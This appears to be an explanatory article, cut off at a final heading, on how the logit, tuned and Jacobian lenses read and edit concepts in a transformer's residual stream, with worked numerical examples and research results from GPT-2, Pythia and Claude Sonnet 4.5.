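# The logit lens and its successors: reading and editing concepts in a transformer's residual stream

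## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean to read or change a concept in it?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes in text, performs a long series of calculations on lists of numbers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate lists are called activations. They aren't labeled with what they represent, so interpretability researchers try to work that out. Tools called lenses convert an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. The logit lens dates from 2020 and the tuned lens from 2023. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A lens associates each word with a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can also use these directions to add,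 remove, or replace concepts in the model's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their lens on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for which the right answer is 8. A model that works this out in steps must first identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language companion to their paper, calls the unspoken word a "stepping stone". If the model represents "spider" at all, it does so in the activations between input and output.

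### From a token to a prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token, a list of numbers that may be hundreds of entries long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The spider prompt has eleven words, so if each word is one token, the model keeps eleven vectors and updates all of them at each layer.

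Each layer makes two additions to every vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write them as follows, with h for the residual stream and ℓ for the number of the layer:

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The first addition comes from attention, which has several heads working in parallel. Each head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to mix transformed copies of the vectors, and adds the result to the stream. The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Roughly, attention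 moves information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

The model computes its next word from the vector at the last position, which began as the embedding of "is". At the first layer, this vector encodes little beyond that word. Any information the model uses about webs and legs has to reach this vector through attention, because no other component moves information between positions.

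Three short steps follow the last layer. The model first normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and similar models use a variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. With either method, doubling every entry of the vector makes practically no difference to the result, so only the vector's direction matters at this point. Modern transformers also normalise the input to each attention and MLP block.

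The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. When a model answers the spider prompt correctly, its logit for "8" is higher than its logit for any other token.

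### Why addition makes the stream a shared memory

Both equations add to the old vector without replacing it, so the residual stream at any layer is the original embedding plus everything that attention and MLPs have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this the standard way to think about transformers. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the thirtieth layer can read directly what the third one wrote.

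Some components probably cancel information already in the stream. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and attention heads with a similar pattern. These may clear space in the stream, which is scarce. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream. *Talking Heads* (2024) gave more direct evidence that layers use the stream to communicate. It traced one mechanism in two language models and found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

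Because each component adds its output to the residual stream and the unembedding W_U is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum with one term for every attention head, one for every MLP and one for the original embedding. The sum is exact when the final normalisation is held fixed at its value for the given input.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector δ to the stream at layer 20, at the position of "webs". Because the stream is additive, δ carries forward into layer 21 and every layer after it. Each of those layers also computes its own contribution from the altered input, so further changes accumulate along the way. Attention heads at later positions read the altered vector too, which carries the edit to "is" and into the answer. Earlier layers and earlier positions are unchanged. Later layers may reinforce δ, make no use of it, or write something that counteracts it.

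### Concepts as directions

The individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no inherent meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the numbers would change but the model would behave identically. If concepts have a simple form in the stream, they must therefore correspond to directions. This idea predates the transformer. Researchers had found that in some systems' word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

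A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and two dimensions are enough to show most of what follows. In this example, an arrow one unit long pointing east stands for "spider", and an arrow of the same length pointing 60 degrees north of east stands for "ant". The activation is the arrow you get by going three units in the spider direction and then one unit in the ant direction. It is a linear combination of the two arrows, with coefficients 3 and 1, and it ends 3.5 units east and about 0.87 units north of where it starts.

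The simplest way to measure how much spider the activation holds is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. It is positive when the two arrows point roughly the same way, negative when they point roughly opposite ways, and zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. If one arrow is one unit long, the inner product also gives the length of the other's projection, which is the shadow it casts along the first arrow's line.

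In the example, the inner product is 3.5 for spider and 2.5 for ant. The ant score is misleading because only one unit of ant was added. The other 1.5 comes from the spider component, since the two arrows point partly in the same direction. Subtracting the entire projection onto the spider arrow also lowers the ant score from 2.5 to 0.75, although the edit was meant to remove only spider. Neither problem would arise if the arrows were orthogonal.

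The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts in a real model work like these arrows. Barez and colleagues define it in two parts. The projection of an activation onto a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting that direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation is approximately a linear combination of concept directions; in the weak version, only some concepts behave this way. The survey finds good support for the weak version but lists many counterexamples to the strong one, such as features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces.

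A space with several thousand dimensions can hold only that many mutually orthogonal (perpendicular) directions, but a language model plausibly has to handle far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored extra features at oblique angles when each feature was rarely active, because features that seldom occur together rarely interfere with each other.

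That was a toy network on synthetic data. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that some of the evidence usually cited for it could have other causes. Lens directions, however, must overlap whether or not the model uses superposition. The Jacobian lens assigns one direction to each vocabulary token at each layer, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

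Crowding also means that an activation can be written as a combination of concept directions in more than one way. Add to the sheet of paper a third arrow for "web", one unit long and 120 degrees from the spider arrow. The activation made of three units of spider and one of ant now exactly equals four units of spider and one of web. The activation alone doesn't determine which description is right. Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for a combination of few directions with no negative coefficients, a reasonable rule, but one that the researcher brings to the data.

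It is also hard to know which direction belongs to which concept. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with W_U. The direction for "spider" halfway through the network may therefore not be the one that would make the model output "spider" at the end.

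### Reading, changing, and what each can prove

To read a concept, a researcher runs the model without altering the run and uses an activation to compute a score for "spider" or a ranking of all words. To change a concept, the researcher alters an activation partway through the run and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The alteration may add a multiple of a concept's direction (steering), remove the component along that direction (ablation), or exchange one concept for another (a swap). The researcher then compares the output with that of a clean pass, a run on the same input without the edit.

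Suppose a lens shows "spider" near the top of its list in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. The model may have identified the animal first and then looked up its number of legs. Or it may have learned to associate "legs" and "spins webs" directly with 8, and represent "spider" without using it to answer. Anthropic compares this second possibility to a scoreboard, which follows the game without influencing it. The reading is correlational evidence that fits both explanations equally well, but an edit can distinguish them. If the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6, as it did in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model doesn't use "spider", the answer should stay 8.

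Researchers had found this gap in work with probes well before the Jacobian lens. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe may score well merely by memorising which words belong to which class. Even a probe that detects the property without memorising shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe detected a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions.

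The layers where probes can read a concept can differ from those where changing it affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count there.

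The clearest evidence in language models that a readable concept can go unused comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on each of eight short passages, each in a recognisable language that the text never named. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model changed its answer when it was asked to name the language, and changed the famous author it named in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. The model used the concept for some tasks but not others, and the readout alone couldn't show which.

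Evidence from edits is also limited. A changed answer shows that the edited direction influences the output, but not how. For instance, the spider direction might contain a little of the direction for "8", so the swap could change the answer without affecting any intermediate step. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. In the passage experiment, the researchers made the exchange at the tokens of the question, so the model may have continued in Spanish by drawing on the passage itself. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that finding one direction that works does not rule out others that carry the same concept. Their example is a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Similarly, a model that still answers 8 after its "spider" direction is removed may also represent the concept in another direction.

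## How does the logit lens read words from a middle layer?

The logit lens reads an activation by cutting the model's run short. A researcher takes the residual-stream vector at some layer, skips all the layers that remain, and applies the steps that normally follow the last one:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The formula gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and sorting them produces the ranked list of words. The researcher doesn't have to train anything. *Lenses*, a teaching page by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), contrasts this with probes, which need labelled examples and a separate classifier for each layer.

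The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post examines GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The largest version has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each position, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, and the transpose of that matrix to turn the last vector into logits. nostalgebraist therefore treated the matrix as a dictionary between tokens and vectors. The dictionary works on the vectors that enter the first layer, which represent the input tokens, and on those that leave the last layer, which represent predictions. The vectors in between have the same length, so a researcher can look them up too.

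It is possible to state exactly what this shortcut leaves out. Each layer adds an update F to the stream, so the model's real logits are

W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + F_(ℓ+2) + … + F_L)

where L is the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting all of these updates to zero. Just before the last layer, that discards a single update. Halfway through the largest GPT-2, it discards 24.

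### A three-word example

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary and two numbers in its residual stream. At some middle layer the activation is h = (1, 2). Without normalisation, each token's logit is the inner product of h with that token's row of W_U. The row for "cat" is (1, 0), so its logit is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The last two columns of the table show the result if the remaining layers add (1, −1), making the final vector (2, 1).

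| Token | Row of W_U | Logit at the middle layer | Probability | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.51 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.19 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.31 |

The logit lens ranks "dog" first at the middle layer, but the model's output is "cat". It also ranks "the" second, above "cat", which is misleading because the activation consists of one unit of "cat", two of "dog" and none of "the". "The" scores higher than "cat" because its row points partly towards the rows for both other words. Rows also overlap in real vocabularies, which have tens of thousands of them.

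Normalisation mainly affects the probabilities. RMSNorm would divide h by about 1.58, which keeps the three tokens in the same order but changes their probabilities to 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32. An activation ten times as long, (10, 20), would give "dog" a probability above 0.99 without normalisation and the same 0.44 with it.

Researchers handle this step differently. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula without normalisation. nostalgebraist normalised the activations but left out the learned scaling that GPT-2 then applies to each entry. In a real model, that scaling can also change the ranking of the words, since it stretches some entries more than others. Two logit-lens results on the same model may therefore differ because researchers normalised the activations differently.

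### How predictions form in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and charted the top-ranked token at each position and layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came words that were wrong but of a plausible kind, such as the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After "model with 175", the lens read "million" partway through. The model's final choice was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". After "an aut", it read "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive".

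The top word alone can hide progress between layers, so the post also tracked how each layer ranked the model's final output token. By the middle layers, that token was usually already near the top of the list of more than 50,000 tokens. GPT-2 seemed to reach a fairly good prediction about halfway through and refine it in the remaining layers.

Some predictions appeared in much later layers. One prompt used the phrase "say plasma" in two consecutive sentences. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. When a text kept repeating itself, readings from the upper half of the network came to reflect the pattern, while those from the lower half did not, even after several repetitions.

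The biggest surprise was how fast the input token disappeared. After a single layer, the reading already resembled the final output, 47 layers later, more than it resembled the input. The post measured this with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. nostalgebraist had expected the readings to shift gradually from resembling the input in the early layers to resembling the output in the late ones.

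Two readers pointed out that this comparison depends on which distribution serves as the reference, because KL divergence isn't symmetric. With the input as the reference, the jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, well above chance in a list of 50,000. The first "plasma" in the prompt kept an especially high rank, perhaps because early layers preserve rare words for later copying. But the tokens that make up "GPT" in the other passage were not preserved nearly as well, which counts against that explanation. In GPT-2, the input token usually drops from the top of the list after one layer, though traces of it last much longer. This evidence comes from a handful of passages, and later models behaved differently.

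### Why one matrix can read many layers

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, so a direction that stands for "dog" at the last layer also stands for "dog" at layer 20. Training doesn't require this, because only the last layer's vector has to be compatible with W_U. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector. Its middle layers would hold the same information as GPT-2's, but the logit lens would return gibberish.

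The three-word model shows how hard this is to detect. Its readings could mean that the model first predicted "dog" and later layers changed the prediction to "cat". Alternatively, the middle layer might store "cat" along the second axis and "dog" along the first, so that (1, 2) already meant "cat" and the later layers only swapped the two entries. Swapping them also adds (1, −1), so the lens readings are identical in both cases.

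Residual connections and weight decay make shared coordinates likely. With a residual connection, a layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates as they were, so they change only if training leads the layers to change them. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours many small steps over a few large ones, because one change of size 10 adds 100 to the penalty while ten changes of size 1 add only 10 in total. nostalgebraist found that these two features explained the smooth progress through GPT-2 but not the abrupt change at the first layer.

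Belrose and colleagues later found support for both parts of that account. They removed one layer at a time from Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing the first layer made them much worse. The predictions barely changed when any other layer was removed, as one would expect if neighbouring layers represent information in much the same way.

Small changes still add up, however. In the larger Pythia 12B, the same researchers found that the further apart two layers were, the less they matched in how the entries of their activations vary together. In many cases the last layer also differed sharply from those before it. This suggests the logit lens may misread earlier layers, since it applies the last layer's matrix to all of them. A few entries with unusually large variation added to the mismatch because they were present at some layers and absent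 at others.

The missing updates cause a separate error. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every activation, W_U decodes activations correctly only when that vector is present. The logit lens leaves it out, so its readings can be wrong even when all layers share the same coordinates. All of these errors shrink towards the end of the network, where few updates remain. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that the stream also often changes little there.

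### Models that the lens reads badly

The method soon failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models built along the lines of GPT-3. In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a second notebook that tried the lens on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It included a variant that skips the middle layers but still runs the last one:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)))

This allows the last layer to convert the activation into the coordinates that W_U uses. According to the post, the variant helps dramatically with some models. But on GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, and they called the variant only partly successful.

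*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied the idea to Huginn, a newer transformer that passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. Huginn's final two layers, called the coda, prepare the result for output. The researchers read each intermediate state twice, once with the ordinary logit lens and once with a "coda lens" that runs those two layers first.

The lens failed in a different way on BLOOM and OPT-125M. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of each model, it often ranked the input token first, whereas in GPT-2 it had shown guesses about the next word. If "webs" ranks first at the position of "webs", the model may be predicting the word again, or the vector may just still resemble its starting value. Anyone who applies the lens to an unfamiliar model has to find out whether the top-ranked tokens reflect the model's predictions or its input.

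The lens's probabilities can also be skewed. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gave each token over a large body of text and compared these averages with those from the model's real output. The lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

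Logit-lens readings move in a predictable direction from layer to layer, because later layers always have to correct the same skew. This undermines the popular description of the charts as a record of the model changing its mind when it encounters new evidence. A rational observer's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, since a bettor who knew the direction could profit from it. Some of the apparent progress between layers is therefore an artefact of the lens. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, was designed to remove these errors.

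### Reading components and weights

Researchers can also multiply the output of a single attention or MLP block by W_U to see which tokens that block makes more likely. The 2021 notebook did this for GPT-2 and related models, and *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) packages the same analysis for newer models such as Llama 3.1. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies W_U to the whole residual stream twice in every layer, just before attention and just before the MLP. It studies models that miscount the characters in a word, to find the point where a wrong count outscores the correct one.

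Researchers can also translate the model's weights into words without running it. Each neuron in an MLP has two sets of weights. One determines how strongly the neuron responds to the stream, and the other is the vector it adds to the stream when it responds. In the three-word model, a neuron that adds (2, 0) would raise the logit of "cat" by 2 and that of "the" by 1, and leave that of "dog" unchanged. Geva and colleagues applied this method to real transformers and found that many of the added vectors promote recognisable groups of words. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a forum discussion from 2021, a commenter summarised an earlier test by Geva's group, saying that the words a neuron promoted were "somewhat predictive" of the actual next word in the texts that activated it most.

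Dar and colleagues extended the approach to all of a model's weights, working mainly with a medium-sized GPT-2. An attention head compares positions using a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a score for how strongly the head links each pair of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary yields about 2.5 billion pairs, so the researchers looked only at the highest-scoring ones. They also trained GPT-2 to classify movie reviews and translated the resulting weight changes into words, and the top words described opinions about films.

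They then tried a harder test, moving a trained classifier from one model to another with the same vocabulary. They converted the classifier's weights into scores over tokens, then converted those scores into the second model's coordinates, with no further training. In 30% of cases, the result classified film reviews with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Vocabulary scores evidently capture something the two models have in common, though most transfers did not reach 70% accuracy. The derivation also ignores normalisation, and it strictly applies only to models that, like GPT-2, compute their logits with a single matrix.

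*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses W_U itself, without using any text or running the model. It applies a standard decomposition that splits the matrix into separate directions ordered by strength. Researchers also use W_U to label the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a feature whose vector, when multiplied by W_U, ranks words about food at the top.

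### English words in other languages, and what a top word shows

One of the best-known logit lens findings comes from Wendler and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that readings in multilingual settings pass through an English-centred stage, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* recounts. When a model translates a French word into Chinese, for instance, the English word would rank high in the middle layers and the Chinese word would overtake it near the final layer.

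When "flower" ranks first, the activation, after normalisation, has a larger inner product with the row for "flower" than with any other row. This doesn't establish that the model translates into English and back. The middle layers may use the English word as a step in the translation, or they may hold a concept of flowers that belongs to no language and whose direction happens to lie closest to the English row. To tell which, a researcher would have to edit the activation and see how the output changes.

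Identifying which languages are present takes some care because short tokens can match words in several languages by accident. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) applied the logit lens to every layer of Aya-23, a multilingual model, and added up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages. To address accidental matches, it applied a threshold of 0.1 to the probabilities.

Some readings are hard to dismiss as accidents because they anticipate words the model has not yet received. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) used the lens on a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. While a user was saying "explain their pros and cons", the middle layers gave "pro" at "their" and "con" at "and", each time one word ahead of the user. At "explain", the lens gave "why", "how" and "personal", but not the next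 word, "their". These are selected examples, so they show that such anticipation happens but not how often.

A word can also top the list without affecting the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. If "spider" were missing from the readings on the spider prompt, the model might still have identified the animal and stored it in coordinates that W_U doesn't fit. The lens also returns a top word even for a meaningless activation, because softmax produces probabilities that add up to one for any vector. A word that stays near the top over several layers and makes sense in context is better evidence than a single entry in a chart, though it is still only a correlation.

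### Where the method stands in 2026

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes how quickly researchers adopted the logit lens across different transformers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls it a standard readout with a well-documented failure at middle layers. This failure matters because unstated intermediate steps, such as "spider", should appear in those layers.

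The Jacobian lens addresses this by multiplying the activation by a separate matrix for each layer before applying the normalisation and W_U. If that matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, checked this in code and found no difference between the two outputs. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* called the Jacobian lens a "straightforward upgrade" to the logit lens.

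Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the Jacobian lens, still find the logit lens "quite useful in practice". They report that the two methods agree closely in the last several layers of the model and diverge further back. In their experience, the logit lens captures much of the same structure in the middle layers, though somewhat less reliably, and its reliability drops most in the earlier layers.

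## What do trained lenses such as the tuned lens gain and lose?

The tuned lens keeps the two steps of the logit lens, the final normalisation and the multiplication by W_U, and puts a learned correction in front of them. Belrose and colleagues fitted one correction, which they call a translator, for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The translator multiplies its input by a square matrix A_ℓ and adds a vector b_ℓ, so it is an affine map. Each part addresses one error of the logit lens. The vector is a single learned constant that replaces the updates the logit lens discards. The matrix converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer.

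In the three-word example, the logit lens read the activation (1, 2) as "dog", although the model's output was "cat". A translator could correct this by adding b = (1, −1), or by using A to swap the two entries. Both give (2, 1) and therefore "cat". But they can give different results for other activations. For example, (3, 0) becomes (4, −1) with the first translator and (0, 3) with the second. Training on many activations determines which one fits the model better.

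### How the training works

Belrose and colleagues ran each model on ordinary text and compared the lens's probabilities with the model's own final probabilities. The loss was the KL divergence between them:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

P is the model's output, Q is the lens's reading, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the three-word example, the logit lens has a loss of about 0.46 bits, and either translator reduces it to zero. The target is the model's prediction, whether or not it matches the next word in the text. A lens trained on the actual next words might learn facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

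The model's weights, including W_U, stay frozen, which keeps the translators small. For the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding for each layer would need about 80 million numbers, while A_ℓ needs about 2.6 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new unembeddings and found that these took considerably longer to train and often predicted worse.

Each translator started as the identity, so the tuned lens began as a logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight GPUs.

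### What training gains

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity expresses a predictor's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices, so a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as a fair choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens's results also varied less between models trained separately. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable.

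The tuned lens also removed most of the logit lens's skew towards particular tokens, which makes the layer-by-layer chart a more reliable record of how well the output can be predicted at each depth.

A translator often works on layers other than the one it was trained for. When Belrose and colleagues applied one to a neighbouring layer of Pythia 12B, its predictions became only slightly worse. They also applied a whole lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens had a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than a lens trained on Vicuna, and on chat conversations the two did not differ significantly.

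One test used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to hijack its behaviour. The researchers used the lens to read the probability of each answer to multiple-choice questions at each layer of Pythia 12B, then looked for unusual patterns. This method separated attacks from normal prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and it usually did better than the same method with the logit lens. However, a simpler detector that used the activations of one middle layer and no lens did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks.

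### Does the lens use what the model uses?

A trained lens could predict well by relying on features that the model itself does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens and then tests whether they also affect the model.

The method first searches for the direction whose erasure changes the lens's output most, as measured by KL divergence. It erases a direction by setting the activation's component along it to the average over the dataset, because setting it to zero could produce an activation unlike any the model normally encounters. It then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, the researchers erase the same directions inside the model and run the remaining layers.

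At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that had the largest effects on the lens's output also tended to have the largest effects on the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

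A second test measured how similarly the lens and the model respond to a change in an activation. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the part of an activation that lay along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's reading and the model's output were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

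### The answer before the model has worked it out

A lens can pass these tests and still do some of the computation that the model does in its later layers. Suppose a residual stream has four numbers, one each for "spider", "ant", "8" and "6". At a middle layer, the model has identified a spider, so the activation is (1, 0, 0, 0). The later layers look up the number of legs and turn this into (0, 0, 1, 0). They likewise turn an ant, (0, 1, 0, 0), into (0, 0, 0, 1).

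A translator trained to match the output will learn to move the first entry to the third place and the second entry to the fourth. This performs the lookup within the lens, so the lens shows "8" at the middle layer, where the model has only identified the animal. "Spider" disappears from the top of the list, even though it is the only concept in the activation.

This lens would pass both causal tests. Erasing the first entry removes the "8" from both the lens's reading and the model's output, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes both from 8 to 6. Using the model's own output as the training target doesn't solve the problem either. It discourages the lens from learning anything the model hasn't learned, but it rewards the lens for predicting what the model will compute in later layers.

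Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their two-hop prompts has the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" as its top word from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", and the logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. "Mars" appeared in some of the tuned lens's readings, but it ranked below output predictions.

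Other prompts gave similar results. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens returned the next letter, while the Jacobian lens returned concepts related to the protein. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens returned blank space, which came next. Gurnee and colleagues chose these six prompts to illustrate how lenses fail, so the examples can't show how often they fail. In their larger comparison, described in the next section, the tuned lens also recovered known intermediate concepts less often than the other two lenses.

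The researchers call the tuned lens "too good at its job" and propose a milder explanation than the four-number example. A real translator is a single matrix fitted to all kinds of text, so it can't store every possible lookup. But early activations may already indicate that the answer will be a colour, and the lens can then output the most likely colour at every layer.

It is also possible that the model itself represents "red" at L38, alongside "Mars". The order in which the other lenses show the two words counts against this, although those lenses also make mistakes. *MicroLens* (2026) used a control that could help here, comparing how often a lens ranks the right answer first with how often it ranks a plausible wrong answer first. If the lens only detects the kind of word that the question requires, the two rates should be similar.

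*MicroLens* applied this control to the logit and Jacobian lenses, on questions that a model answered correctly after written reasoning. On multi-hop questions, the right answer ranked first somewhere before the reasoning began in 39% of cases with the logit lens and 43% with the Jacobian lens, compared with at most 5% for the wrong answer. So an early answer isn't always an artefact of a lens trained to predict outputs. Applying the same control to the tuned lens would show how much of its early "red" comes from information that the answer is a colour.

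### A correction that ignores the input

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens mainly because of the vector b_ℓ. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_ℓ, the two lenses gave almost identical readings. They also compared the directions that the two lenses assign to each token and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This comparison covers only the matrix A_ℓ, because b_ℓ does not affect the directions.

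The matrix was therefore close to the identity in these layers, and the whole advantage came from b_ℓ. Because that vector is the same for every input, it can make the reading look more like the model's typical output, but it can't reveal anything about the input text. A lower KL divergence at these layers doesn't show whether the lens has found more information in the activation.

The tuned lens may not stay close to the identity in early layers for every model. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses on GPT-2 Small with a restricted matrix that could make only simple changes to the identity. These lenses had the most trouble matching the ordinary tuned lens in early layers, and at layer 0 the two agreed on the top word only 56.7% of the time. They should have matched easily there if the ordinary lens barely changed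 the identity, so its matrix seems to make substantial changes in the early layers of this much smaller model.

Training a lens can also make noise look meaningful. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to translate attention weights in a small Pythia model into lists of words, and scored each list by how similar its words were. With the logit lens, lists from the real weights scored 0.116 on average, and lists from randomly shuffled weights scored 0.070. With the tuned lens, the real weights scored 0.167 and the shuffled weights 0.116. Shuffled weights read through the tuned lens looked as coherent as real weights read through the logit lens. A list of related words is weak evidence unless the researcher knows what the lens produces from random input.

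### When forecasting the output is the goal

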